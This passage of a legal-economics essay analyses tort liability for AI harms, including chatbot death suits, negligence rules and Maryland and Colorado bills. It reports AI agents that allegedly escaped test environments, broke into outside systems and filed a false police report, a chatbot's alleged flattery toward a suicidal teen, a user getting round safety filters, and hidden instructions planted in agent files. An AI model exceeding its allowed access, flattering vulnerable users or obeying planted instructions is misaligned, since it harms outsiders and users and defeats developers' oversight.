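Below the limit, releases don't reduce safety in this example. A developer that expects to escape liability a quarter of the time still buys the whole program. Above the limit it buys nothing, and the customers lose another $2.0 million a year. Other gaps in enforcement lower the limit. If three victims in ten never trace their loss to the model, a careless developer expects to pay at most $1.75 million, and it stops training once *q* passes about 43%.

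When the developer can buy training in any amount and pays only for the harm its carelessness adds, even a small chance of release from liability reduces its spending. If that chance, *q*, is one third, the developer stops buying training when another dollar of it would prevent $1.50 of harm, because it expects to save only a dollar in damages.

The kind of accident matters too. Suppose courts always release the developer when an outsider has misused the agent, and never when the agent makes a mistake on its own. Then *q* might average 20%, low enough that the developer would still buy the training. But the developer would have no reason to buy a $0.1 million filter that stops outsiders from planting hidden instructions in the agent's files. Even if the filter prevented $0.3 million of the remaining harm, the developer would never have had to pay for that harm.

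Li and colleagues' argument against holding developers liable for unforeseeable risks also applies to misuse. Developers cannot build a safeguard against a danger no one has thought of, though freeing them from liability gives them less reason to look for it.

Releasing developers from liability for foreseeable misuse is much harder to justify. Safeguards are the developer's main means of preventing it, and a release removes the financial reason to build them. A jury can already weigh two arguments for a release when it decides whether the developer should have had a particular filter. Any loss of usefulness to millions of honest people is part of the filter's burden under the Hand formula, and the filter prevents less harm if a criminal it blocks will simply switch to another model. A judge who treats the crime as superseding stops the jury from considering either argument.

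Another drawback of foreseeability is that a developer can make itself look more careless by studying the risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that companies will avoid investigating or documenting dangers so as not to create evidence for future plaintiffs. They suggest that legislatures require such investigation, count it as evidence of reasonable care, or, for some risks, replace negligence with strict liability, under which a developer gains nothing by staying ignorant.

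### The chatbot death suits

American courts are now hearing these arguments in suits over suicides and killings by people who had long conversations with chatbots. Megan Garcia brought one of the first in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbot service, along with its two founders and Google. According to her complaint, her son had become addicted to the service and attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character.

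*Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes the core defense arguments, which were that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, that product liability law did not cover a service like Character.AI, and that the company owed no legal duty. In May 2025, early in the case, Judge Conway of the federal court in Orlando rejected most of them. She wrote that the defendants had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the service to the public, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. For the failure-to-warn claim, she also accepted Garcia's allegation that Garcia would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. Garcia would have had to prove this "but for" argument at trial.

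The ruling also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had originally built the underlying model and then helped integrate its technology into the app, and Judge Conway let her pursue it as a component maker. Under the Florida law that the judge applied, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective, or if it took a substantial part in building it into a product that became defective as a result. Goldman, in the sharply critical *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, reads the ruling as a sign that any company that supplies a model could be strictly liable for whatever others build with it. That would be a large change for developers, but the ruling rested on narrower facts, and a developer that merely sells access to its model to thousands of deployers is in a different position from the one Garcia alleged Google was in.

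Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and four others, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. No jury heard the case, so it is unknown whether the suicide would have counted as a superseding cause. Most strong tort claims settle, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe, and this slows the growth of the law. The legal rule still matters, because each side bargains based on its own guess about *q*.

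*Raine v. OpenAI* may produce an answer. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. They alleged that OpenAI had technology that blocked users who asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). If that is right, the burden of this precaution would have been small, because the technology already existed.

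OpenAI's answer relies on causation. In a passage that Futurism quotes, the company attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". It said that he was under age and had broken its terms of use. The company also said he had disguised his intentions to get around the safety filters, though ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family replied that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

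Those referrals help OpenAI show that it took some care, but they weaken its claim that the use was unforeseeable, since the company had evidently prepared for users in that kind of danger. The terms of use are a weak argument for the same reason. If breaking them were enough to make a use unforeseeable, a company could escape liability for any danger by forbidding it in the small print, without having to prevent it.

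The case has moved slowly. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Five of the eight cases described in the petition involve deaths (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In August the new trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. Four more suits followed in October, and the group behind them expects these to join the others (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). By early December no ruling on OpenAI's causation defenses had been reported.

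Another pair of suits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The plaintiffs say his conversations with ChatGPT contributed to both deaths. A state suit concerns the killing and a federal suit the suicide. OpenAI wanted the federal case to wait, but Judge Seeborg let it proceed in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The two courts could therefore examine the same safeguards and conversations and reach different results, because one applies the rule on crimes and the other the rule on suicide. That would be an odd outcome for the developer's incentives, since one safeguard might have prevented both deaths.

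Lawsuits over mass shootings raise the question of how much a developer must have known about a user's plans to be liable. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff argued that ChatGPT should have had guardrails that alerted someone who could involve the police, as PBS reported in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company spokesperson said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources, as IBTimes UK reported in *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention*. This is partly an argument about cause in fact, because a gunman who could have found the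 answers elsewhere might have done the same without ChatGPT.

The "could not have known" defense is weaker in the suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where the attacker killed eight people. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Edelson PC, the law firm representing some of the families, OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's account months earlier. The complaints allege that about 12 employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm, that company leaders overruled them, and that the attacker opened a second account after OpenAI banned the first. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized. These are mostly allegations, but they show a problem with a test based on actual knowledge. OpenAI is exposed because it checked its users' conversations, while a rival that never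 did so could truthfully say it knew nothing. Courts should therefore also ask what a reasonably careful company would have found out.

### Models that entered outside systems during tests

In the chatbot suits, the developer can blame the user, but in 2026 several developers' models caused trouble while the developers themselves were running them. In July, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from supposedly protected environments, reached the open internet and hacked into another company's platform, and OpenAI did not find out until days later. The complaint also describes an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

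Van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a similar case in 2024. In their example, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought the company could be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions.

Proximate cause is a weak defense when a model escapes during its developer's own test. The company both trained and ran the model, so no user's or criminal's act comes between its carelessness and the harm, and in California it cannot defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own. It could still blame a contractor that set up the test badly, or the owner of a poorly secured website, but courts would probably treat them as also at fault and divide the loss among all the parties. The company would also have difficulty calling another escape unforeseeable after the publicity about earlier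 ones. Jorge Monroy, a consultant, warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see even unexpected behavior by an AI system as a foreseeable result of weak safeguards.

Damages are more likely to be the victims' difficulty. A false tip wastes some police time, and a break-in may take its target a few days to investigate, which may not be worth a lawsuit. In theory, even if developers pay little for small incidents, the prospect of paying for a catastrophe should be enough to make them careful, provided they could pay. The four advocacy groups behind the November complaint are seeking an injunction rather than damages against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies under California's unfair competition law. Bernard and Hendrix report that eight state attorneys general cited OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face,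 a platform for sharing AI models, in suits they filed in October, and that Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises the more basic question of whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger that an agent will harm outsiders. In the database example, that remaining danger is the $0.5 million of yearly harm that victims bear under a negligence rule. The outsiders in the 2026 incidents had not bought anything or agreed to any risk.

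### Proposals on liability for misuse

On September 30, 2026, several US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models when someone misuses them. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The effect would depend on which defenses developers could raise. A law that made developers pay for all misuse would reduce *q* to zero for the harms it covered, but it would also make them pay for misuse they could not have prevented. A law limited to misuse that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped would preserve the incentive without making developers liable for unpreventable misuse, though courts would have to decide which safeguards were reasonable.

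Since 2005, the federal Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act has barred most suits against gun makers over criminals' use of their products. A similar law for AI would raise *q* to nearly 100% for third-party misuse, even in states whose courts would otherwise have let a jury decide. Colorado's law on automated decisions instead bases its dividing line on the uses a developer intended.

Van der Merwe and colleagues advise against giving AI companies a broad liability shield like the one Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives online platforms for what their users post. They are more open to a conditional shield, which would protect only developers that follow certain regulations or standards, but they worry that it would discourage companies from doing more than the standards require. The database example supports both their openness to a conditional shield and their worry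 about it. If the standard requires the training program, the developer complies, just as it would under an accurate negligence rule. But if the standard's drafters didn't know about hidden instructions, a developer that met the standard would have no reason to spend another $0.1 million on the filter, even though the filter would prevent three times that much harm.

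## When the injured person was also careless

A developer that cannot blame a criminal or a reckless user can often blame the person who is suing. *Negligence Systems* (Joyce, McNamee and colleagues, 2004), a study for Maryland's legislature, describes a driver who stopped at a stop sign, looked for traffic and began to cross a major road. A speeding car with its headlights off hit the driver, who was left paralyzed from the neck down. Maryland required drivers entering a major road to yield, so the injured driver counted as careless and recovered nothing. Under comparative negligence, a jury could have assigned most of the loss to the speeding motorist. In the standard economic model, people behave the same way under both rules.

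### Why both rules can lead everyone to take care

In the database example, suppose the deployer always adds its confirmation screen, and courts set due care at the efficient level and never misjudge whether someone met it. If the developer and the customers are both careless, a jury assigns the customers 10% of the fault. The table shows what each side expects to pay per year for care and losses combined.

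| Developer | Customers | Yearly probability | Contributory: developer / customers | Pure comparative: developer / customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.5% | $1.0m / $0.6m | $1.0m / $0.6m |
| Careless | Careful | 2.5% | $2.5m / $0.1m | $2.5m / $0.1m |
| Careful | Careless | 1.0% | $1.0m / $1.0m | $1.0m / $1.0m |
| Careless | Careless | 3.0% | $0 / $3.0m | $2.7m / $0.3m |

Customers who expect the developer to be careful will withdraw the unneeded access rights, because that is cheaper for them than doing nothing. Withdrawing the rights costs them $0.1 million, and they bear the remaining $0.5 million of harm, for a total of $0.6 million. If they do nothing, they are the only careless party, so they recover nothing and bear $1.0 million.

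As under the plain negligence rule, a developer that expects careful customers will train the model, because training costs $1.0 million and not training would cost $2.5 million in damages. The deployer will run its $0.4 million screen, because skipping it while everyone else is careful would cost $1.5 million in damages. Nobody gains by being the only careless one, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to be careful.

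The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Write x* for the developer's efficient care and y* and z* for the efficient care of the deployer and the victim. Efficient care minimizes the total of care and expected harm, so for any lower level x,

x* < x* + p(x*, y*, z*) × h ≤ x + p(x, y*, z*) × h

The left side is what a careful developer pays and the right side is what a careless one pays.

The proof never uses the percentages, because a party that is careless alone has 100% of the fault. *Comparative Vigilance*, a paper on liability rules, likewise notes that comparative negligence divides a loss only when both sides are negligent. If everyone expects everyone else to be careful, that never happens, and the two rules give identical results.

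### A developer that expects careless customers

The rules give different results in the last row of the table. The electronics store owner ignored two emails about free backups, and many businesses leave old access rights in place for years because they treat a small risk as no risk. A developer can often see such carelessness in its own usage data. If it expects careless customers, it can skip the training and owe nothing under contributory negligence. Under pure comparative negligence, it would owe $2.7 million, slightly more than it would owe to careful customers, because carelessness makes the accident more likely.

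The training is still worth buying when customers are careless, because it would cut the yearly probability of harm from 3% to 1%, reducing expected harm by $2.0 million at a cost of $1.0 million. Under contributory negligence the developer doesn't buy it, and the social cost is $3.4 million instead of $2.4 million.

Usually only some customers are careful. If careless customers hold a fraction *f* of the data, the developer under contributory negligence expects to owe (1 − *f*) × $2.5 million, and it skips the training once *f* passes 60%. Careless victims therefore have the same effect as judges who release the developer from liability for some accidents, and the two effects multiply. If careless customers hold half the data and the developer has a one-in-four chance of release, it expects to owe about $0.94 million and skips the training, though neither problem alone would make it do so.

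Courts have softened the rule in several ways. Contributory negligence usually does not protect a reckless defendant. Under the "last clear chance" doctrine, a careless victim can still recover in full if the defendant had a fresh opportunity to avoid the harm. Joyce and colleagues describe a Maryland passenger who accepted a ride on the hood of a car and was thrown off when the driver accelerated. The driver had the last chance to prevent the injury and had to pay. In an AI accident, this exception would be more likely to help a victim against a deployer that was monitoring the agent as it worked than against a developer that had finished training it months earlier and had no fresh opportunity to prevent the harm.

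Juries also soften the rule by ignoring it when they find it unfair. If jurors overlooked the customers' carelessness and awarded full damages in more than a third of cases, the developer would owe over $1.0 million a year and would buy the training after all. But some cases never reach a jury, because American injury lawyers are typically paid a share of the winnings and nothing if they lose. Joyce and colleagues point out that few lawyers in a contributory negligence state will therefore accept a client who was plainly careless.

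### The bar at half the fault

Most states use comparative negligence with a cutoff, so developers there face a mixture of the two rules. If customers are careless and there is no training, the expected harm is $3.0 million, and the developer owes that amount minus the customers' share.

| Customers' share of fault | Pure comparative | 50% bar | 51% bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.70m | $2.70m | $2.70m |
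| 40% | $1.80m | $1.80m | $1.80m |
| 50% | $1.50m | $0 | $1.50m |
| 51% | $1.47m | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $1.20m | $0 | $0 |
| 70% | $0.90m | $0 | $0 |

Under the pure form, the developer buys the $1.0 million training until the customers' share of fault passes about 67%. A bar lowers that point to 50%, so the developer skips training it would otherwise have bought when the customers' share is between 50% and about 67%. Above that range, it skips the training under either rule. If courts also excuse accidents that the training would not have prevented, the developer owes a share of only $2.0 million and would stop buying the training at 50% even without a bar. In this example, adding a bar would then reduce safety by almost nothing.

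A bar also gives developers a strong reason to spend money on lawyers and expert witnesses, which doesn't make the agent safer. Under a 51% bar, raising the customers' share of the fault from 50% to 51% saves the developer $50 million on a single accident, unless jurors who know about the bar adjust their percentages to avoid it.

States that use a bar must also decide whose fault to compare with the victim's. Joyce and colleagues give the example of a victim with 40% of the fault and three defendants with 20% each. Most states compare the 40% with the defendants' combined 60%, and the victim recovers. A handful compare it with each defendant's 20%, and the victim gets nothing. The second method works poorly for AI, where a model developer, an app maker and a user often share the blame. The more companies there are in the supply chain, the smaller each one's share, and the more easily a moderately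 careless victim's share exceeds that of any single company.

### The economists' case for comparative negligence

Contributory and comparative negligence work equally well when courts are perfect, so economists who preferred one of them had to consider courts that make mistakes. Haddock and Curran (1985) and Cooter and Ulen (1986) argued that comparative negligence is better when courts can judge people's care only roughly. Part of their argument is that under contributory negligence, a victim whom a jury wrongly finds slightly careless recovers nothing. Victims therefore have reason to take more care than is worthwhile, while injurers have a chance of paying nothing. Under comparative negligence, a small mistake by the court usually changes the damages only slightly.

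Rubinfeld (1987) looked instead at people who face different costs of taking care. Suppose one customer, a hospital, relies on an old billing program that would break without the broad access rights, so withdrawing them would cost more than the harm it prevents. The hospital should keep them, but a court that holds every customer to the same standard may still call it careless. If so, a careless developer owes the hospital nothing under contributory negligence and most of its loss under comparative negligence. Rubinfeld showed that a properly designed sharing rule can do better than all-or-nothing rules when people's costs differ in this way.

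Bar-Gill (2001), in *Does Uncertainty Call for Comparative Negligence?*, rejected as invalid the argument that court error favors comparative negligence. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003), in *The Uneasy Case for Comparative Negligence*, ran numerical simulations in which other rules could outperform comparative negligence when courts make errors. They also answered the argument about differing costs by showing that people can sort themselves into careful and careless according to their own costs under every negligence rule. They concluded that efficiency does little to explain why so many American states have switched to comparative negligence.

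A later article, *Relative Fault and Efficient Negligence*, defends comparative negligence more narrowly. It argues that all negligence rules perform alike if courts demand too little care, but that if courts demand too much, comparative negligence makes it easier for both sides to ignore the excessive standard when that is efficient.

In the database example, suppose the court again requires the $1.4 million training program instead of the $1.0 million one, and requires customers to spend $0.4 million on access controls that are hardly better than the $0.1 million version. If both sides stick with the cheaper precautions, both are technically negligent. Suppose the jury then splits the remaining $0.5 million of harm equally. The developer pays $1.25 million in all, less than the $1.4 million that compliance would cost, and the customers pay $0.35 million, less than $0.4 million, so neither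 wants to switch. Under contributory negligence, the customers would buy the required controls to collect the whole $0.5 million, and the developer would then have reason to buy the wasteful program.

That defense should carry some weight for AI, because jurors who know little about training could easily demand precautions that do not help. They could just as easily accept too little precaution, and then the choice between the rules would not matter. *Victim or Injurer* (Kim and Feldman, 2003) makes a different case for comparative negligence. It finds that only pure comparative negligence and an equal split guarantee efficient care when nobody knows in advance whether they will be the injurer or the victim. That condition fits two motorists well, but not a developer and its customers, who know which side of the lawsuit they will be on.

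Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar showed that comparative negligence is not always better than contributory negligence, but contributory negligence can still lead AI developers to spend too little on safety. Under that rule, a developer that expects careless customers skips training even when courts are perfectly accurate. The strength of the case against contributory negligence therefore depends on how often victims of AI are careless and whether they could have done much to reduce the danger.

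### What a victim of AI can know or do

Some victims have no way to guard against an AI system in particular. The electronics store owner did not hire the agent and had never heard of it. A pedestrian may not know that a computer is driving the approaching car. If such a person is not at fault, both rules give full compensation. But a pedestrian who was looking at a phone might be assigned 5% of the blame, and in most places with contributory negligence that is enough to lose the claim. This rule does little to make pedestrians more careful, since they already have a strong reason to avoid being run over, but it removes the developer's whole payment.

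A driver told to supervise a driver-assistance system knows about the danger but may find it hard to act on, because watching a car steer itself correctly for hours is tedious and attention drifts. Under the Hand formula, the burden of constant vigilance counts in the driver's favor, and a camera that checks the driver's eyes may be a less burdensome precaution. Some states reach a similar result through product law. Joyce and colleagues report that these states do not reduce a victim's damages when the product lacked a safety feature that would have prevented the injury, because the maker should not benefit from behavior that its design should have prevented.

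The driver's share of the fault can be large. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over harm to bystanders in a crash, the jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver. A driver with that share who sued over his own injuries would recover a third of his losses under pure comparative negligence and nothing under either kind of bar. A developer in a state with a bar may therefore pay for harm to bystanders but seldom for harm to inattentive drivers, so it will value an eye-tracking camera mainly for the bystander injuries it prevents.

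Many jurors will think a person careless for trusting a chatbot's answer despite a warning that it makes mistakes. But checking every answer takes the time that the chatbot was supposed to save, and a warning attached to every answer does not help the user find the wrong ones. Such a warning costs the developer almost nothing and shifts some of the blame to the user. In a state that bars claims by people who bear too much of the fault, it may shift enough to end the claim. A specific warning is more useful to the user. If an agent warns that it is about to delete 40,000 order records, the user can easily check before it does so, and a user who ignores the warning deserves a larger share of the fault.

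A second Maryland bill, the General Assembly's *Consumer Protection and Product Liability* (2026), would have required chatbots to display certain warnings and treated the chatbots as products for some claims. If a legislature requires warnings, it should say whether a user who read one and carried on is at fault. Otherwise a requirement meant to protect users could reduce the damages they recover.

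### What happened in states that switched

Most of the evidence comes from car accidents, because American courts have applied both rules most often there. *An Empirical Test of the Comparative and Contributory Negligence Rules* (White, 1989) models drivers who do not know whether they will cause a crash or suffer one, and tests the model on rear-end collisions that went to court. Drivers had stronger incentives to be careful under contributory negligence, and their incentives under comparative negligence were weaker than the efficient level. This is the most direct evidence against comparative negligence, but it covers only the small and unusual set of collisions that people litigate, and it concerns drivers rather than companies.

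Shanley (1985), in *Comparative Negligence and Jury Behavior*, studied 675 car-accident trials in San Francisco in the 1970s, about half of them from before California adopted comparative negligence. The change raised awards by less than the law implied, because juries strictly followed neither the old rule nor the new one. The effect was still considerably larger than experts had assumed. Joyce and colleagues describe jurors' habit of deducting twice for the victim's fault. If a victim who was 10% at fault lost $100,000, a jury might lower the damages to $90,000 and then have the 10% taken off again, leaving $81,000.

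Illinois switched in 1981. A review of the first 1,076 jury trials afterward found that victims won 59% of them, up from 50%, and that their awards were reduced by an average of 43%. Shanley doubted these figures because they left out settlements and nobody knew how jurors had behaved before the switch. Another series of RAND studies, covering 1960 to 1987, also found that victims in Chicago and San Francisco won more often after the change and that typical awards were smaller. But Chicago victims also began winning more often in types of cases where their own fault was rarely an issue, so something besides the rule was also changing.

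Studies of insurance costs found larger effects but used weaker methods. Professors at the University of North Carolina compared average premiums across states and estimated that North Carolina's car-insurance premiums in 1985 would have been about 32% higher under modified comparative negligence and 93% to 117% higher under pure comparative negligence. They did not account for road quality, population density and many other factors. California and New York, which chose the pure form, already had premiums more than double North Carolina's when they switched.

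A study of Delaware and Maryland had a better design, because it compared a state that switched with a neighbor that did not. Claims costs for bodily injury grew by 11.3% a year in Delaware before its 1984 switch and by 18.6% a year in the four years after it. In Maryland the growth rate fell from 12.1% to 9.2%. Delaware's growth rate therefore rose by about ten percentage points relative to Maryland's. But two states are a small sample, and Maryland's trial lawyers produced figures for 1985 to 1987 in which Maryland's costs grew faster than Delaware's.

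The Maryland Rules Committee's *Special Report to Court of Appeals on Aspects of Contributory Negligence* (2011) found no consensus about the effects of switching away from contributory negligence, and reported that critics had called most of the studies sloppy or incomplete. It expressed particular suspicion of studies whose sponsors got the conclusion they wanted. The only undisputed fact was that no state had ever switched back.

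These studies mostly measured what insurers paid, which can rise because there are more accidents or because more victims are compensated. Only White examined people's incentives to be careful. There is better evidence that drivers respond to a much larger change in liability. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities* used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998 and found that no-fault laws, which reduce drivers' liability for accidents, raised traffic deaths by about 6%. Drivers risk their own lives as well as their money, but a software developer is in no physical danger when its agent deletes a customer's data, so expected damages probably affect its decisions more than a motorist's.

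### Maryland's House Bill 712

Maryland adopted contributory negligence in 1847, and its legislators have been trying to abolish it since at least 1966. Joyce and colleagues count bills to do so in 29 of the 38 regular sessions up to 2004. One chamber passed such a bill seven times, and the other stopped it every time. In February 2026 Delegate Grammer proposed a narrower change. House Bill 712, published as the Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026), would have dropped contributory negligence only for claims against developers and deployers of certain AI systems.

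The bill covered generative AI and "high-impact" systems such as those used in vehicles, medical devices and hiring. Under its rule of pure comparative negligence, a victim's carelessness would reduce the award by the victim's percentage of fault but never bar it. The developer and the deployer could be jointly and severally liable for their combined portion, and could not argue in their defense that the AI system had acted autonomously. *Comparative Negligence with Joint & Several Liability* (2012), a law review essay, had already called that pairing of rules the best of both worlds.

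If both the developer and its customers were careless, the bill would have raised the developer's expected damages in the database example from nothing to $2.7 million a year, which is more than the training would cost. The bill would also, oddly, have treated AI differently from everything else. A customer with 10% of the fault would collect $90 million if an AI agent destroyed $100 million of data, but nothing if a careless human technician destroyed it.

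The bill looks less favorable to victims when compared with Maryland's existing product law. The Rules Committee explained that contributory negligence is not a defense to a strict liability claim in Maryland, so if a court accepted that the agent was a defective product, the same customer might already collect the full $100 million. Under the bill, the customer would have to prove a lack of reasonable care and would receive a reduced award. Victims could still bring the older claims, because the bill was meant to supplement them. Its main benefit would therefore have gone to people whose product claims fail, for instance because a judge decides that software is a service.

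Other provisions favored developers. A user aged 17 or over could not win a failure-to-warn claim over a danger that was known or should have been obvious. A system would be presumed not defective if its developer had documented its testing, followed industry best practice, reduced foreseeable risks as far as possible and disclosed them. The drafting was also loose. Read literally, one clause required a victim alleging bad design to prove that the developer *had* accounted for foreseeable uses, which would help the developer's case.

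Trial lawyers and business groups, who usually fight over tort law, both objected to the bill as written at the committee hearing on February 25. The Maryland Association for Justice's *2026 Written Testimony* (2026), on behalf of trial lawyers, supported the bill only if legislators removed the presumption. The association argued that a company could follow best practice on paper while its product kept hurting people. The Maryland Chamber of Commerce's *House Bill 712* (2026) opposed the whole bill, calling it uncertain, a burden on innovation and a duplicate of existing product law. An insurers' association also opposed it, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026).

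The trial lawyers may have overrated the presumption. Victims would have had to prove a lack of reasonable care anyway, so a presumption against them adds less than it would under strict liability. In the example, the developer would save money by skipping the training only if the presumption defeated more than 63% of valid claims. The Chamber's complaint about duplication has some basis, given the strict liability route, but the bill could not both merely duplicate existing law and be a sweeping expansion of liability.

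The bill appears to have died in committee. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) lists only the version introduced in February, and the session closed on April 13. Bills that had not passed by then must start again in a later session (McQueen, 2026). For now, a careless victim of an AI system in Maryland can recover damages only if a court treats the system as a product or a jury overlooks the carelessness.

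## Dividing fault between developer, deployer and user

After an AI agent destroys a customer's data, the developer will usually blame the company that deployed it, and that company will blame the developer or whoever was operating the agent. If all of them were careless, the jury splits the loss among them. A company that expects to pay only a third of every loss may decide that preventing those losses is not worth the money.

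### Why sharing a loss weakens the incentive to prevent it

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström considered a group whose joint output depends on everyone's effort, where nobody can observe how hard any one member works. If five partners split the profits equally, a partner who works an extra hour keeps only a fifth of what that hour earns, so they all work too little. Holmström proved that when people can vary their effort by small amounts, no way of dividing the output solves this if the shares add up to exactly the whole.

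Accident losses have the same structure. Suppose a court ignored fault and charged the developer, the deployer and the customers fixed percentages of every loss in the database example. The developer's training costs $1.0 million a year and prevents $2.0 million of harm, so the developer would pay for the training only if charged at least half of the loss. The deployer's confirmation screen costs $0.4 million and prevents $1.0 million, so the deployer would need to be charged at least 40%. The customers would withdraw the unneeded access rights only if charged at least 20%. Those percentages add up to 110%, so no division of the loss would get all three to act.

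A judge concerned only with the two companies could get both to take their precautions, for instance by charging the developer 55% of the harm and the deployer 45%. That works because each precaution is a yes-or-no choice that saves far more than it costs. But a developer that can buy training in any amount cuts back as soon as its share falls below 100%. With a one-third share, it stops when another dollar of training would still prevent $3 of harm.

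Negligence law can avoid the problem because courts consider what each party did as well as the loss. Landes and Posner asked in 1980 why anyone would pay for care that benefits somebody else, and in another article that year they explained why joint wrongdoers may still take care under a negligence rule. As in the database example, a party that is careless alone bears the whole loss, so every party faces the threat of paying all of it, even though the court never collects more than one full loss. Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz (1989) compared liability rules for companies that dump waste at the same site and found that a negligence standard could lead the companies to take efficient care where shared strict liability did not.

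### A developer that expects a careless deployer

This reasoning fails if a party expects the others to be careless. A developer may know, perhaps from support requests, that a deployer runs the agent without a confirmation screen. If the customers are still careful, the training cuts the yearly probability of losing the data from 3.5% to 1.5%, so it is still worth buying.

Suppose that if the developer also skips the training, the jury assigns 33% of the fault to the developer and 67% to the deployer, and each pays only its own share. Under strict liability, suppose the developer's share stays at 33% whether or not it trains the model. The table shows the developer's expected annual damages.

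| Rule | Without training | With training | Saved by training | Buys the $1.0m training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $1.155m | $0 | $1.155m | Yes |
| Strict liability | $1.155m | $0.495m | $0.66m | No |
| Negligence, preventable accidents only | $0.66m | $0 | $0.66m | No |

The training saves less under strict liability because the developer goes on paying 33% of the harm that remains.

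Write *s* for the developer's share, *c* for the cost of training, *h* for the harm, and p₀ and p₁ for the probability of an accident without and with the training. The developer buys the training if:

- under negligence, s × p₀ × h > c, so *s* must exceed $1.0 million ÷ $3.5 million, or about 29%
- under strict liability, s × (p₀ − p₁) × h > c, so *s* must exceed $1.0 million ÷ $2.0 million, or 50%.

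Negligence has an advantage only because it charges a careless developer for accidents that the training would not have prevented. If courts exclude those accidents, as Kahan's argument about causation suggests they should, the developer owes 33% of $2.0 million, and the break-even share is 50% under both rules.

This result assumes that the jury still splits the loss from the remaining accidents, which is harder to justify. In the example, the training and the confirmation screen prevent different accidents. A court that could tell these accidents apart would find that the missing screen played no part in the ones training would have prevented. It would hold the developer liable for the full $2.0 million, and the developer would pay for the training. Splitting the loss makes sense when either precaution would have prevented the accident, or when nobody can tell which one would have. A good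 log of the agent's actions could therefore keep the deployer's carelessness from reducing what the developer owes.

Juries may also adjust the developer's share based on its conduct. Under strict liability, the training would pay for itself if it lowered the developer's share from 33% to about 10%. But jurors would have to understand fairly well what the developer had done, which would remove one advantage of strict liability.

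Adding parties who share fault weakens the developer's incentive to spend on safety. Suppose the deployer hires a freelance consultant to operate the agent, and the jury blames this user for a vague instruction. If the developer's share of fault drops from 33% to 20%, a careless developer expects to pay only $0.7 million. It then skips the training even under ordinary negligence, although the training costs the same and prevents as much harm as before.

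The deployer in this example is making a mistake by not buying the $0.4 million screen, which would spare it the roughly $2.3 million a year it expects to pay for 67% of the fault. If the deployer bought the screen, the developer would be the only careless party and would face $2.5 million in damages, so the developer would buy the training. The developer's incentive therefore depends partly on whether deployers respond to their own liability.

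### Colorado's rule for discrimination suits

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 includes a rule for dividing fault between developers and deployers. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 14, 2026, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), and it applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It covers software that materially influences decisions about people's education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care or public benefits.

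The fault rule covers only suits under the state's discrimination laws, so it would not apply to the database accident. A typical case might involve a résumé-ranking tool that ranks older applicants lower. A rejected applicant could sue both the employer, which is the deployer, and the developer that sold the tool.

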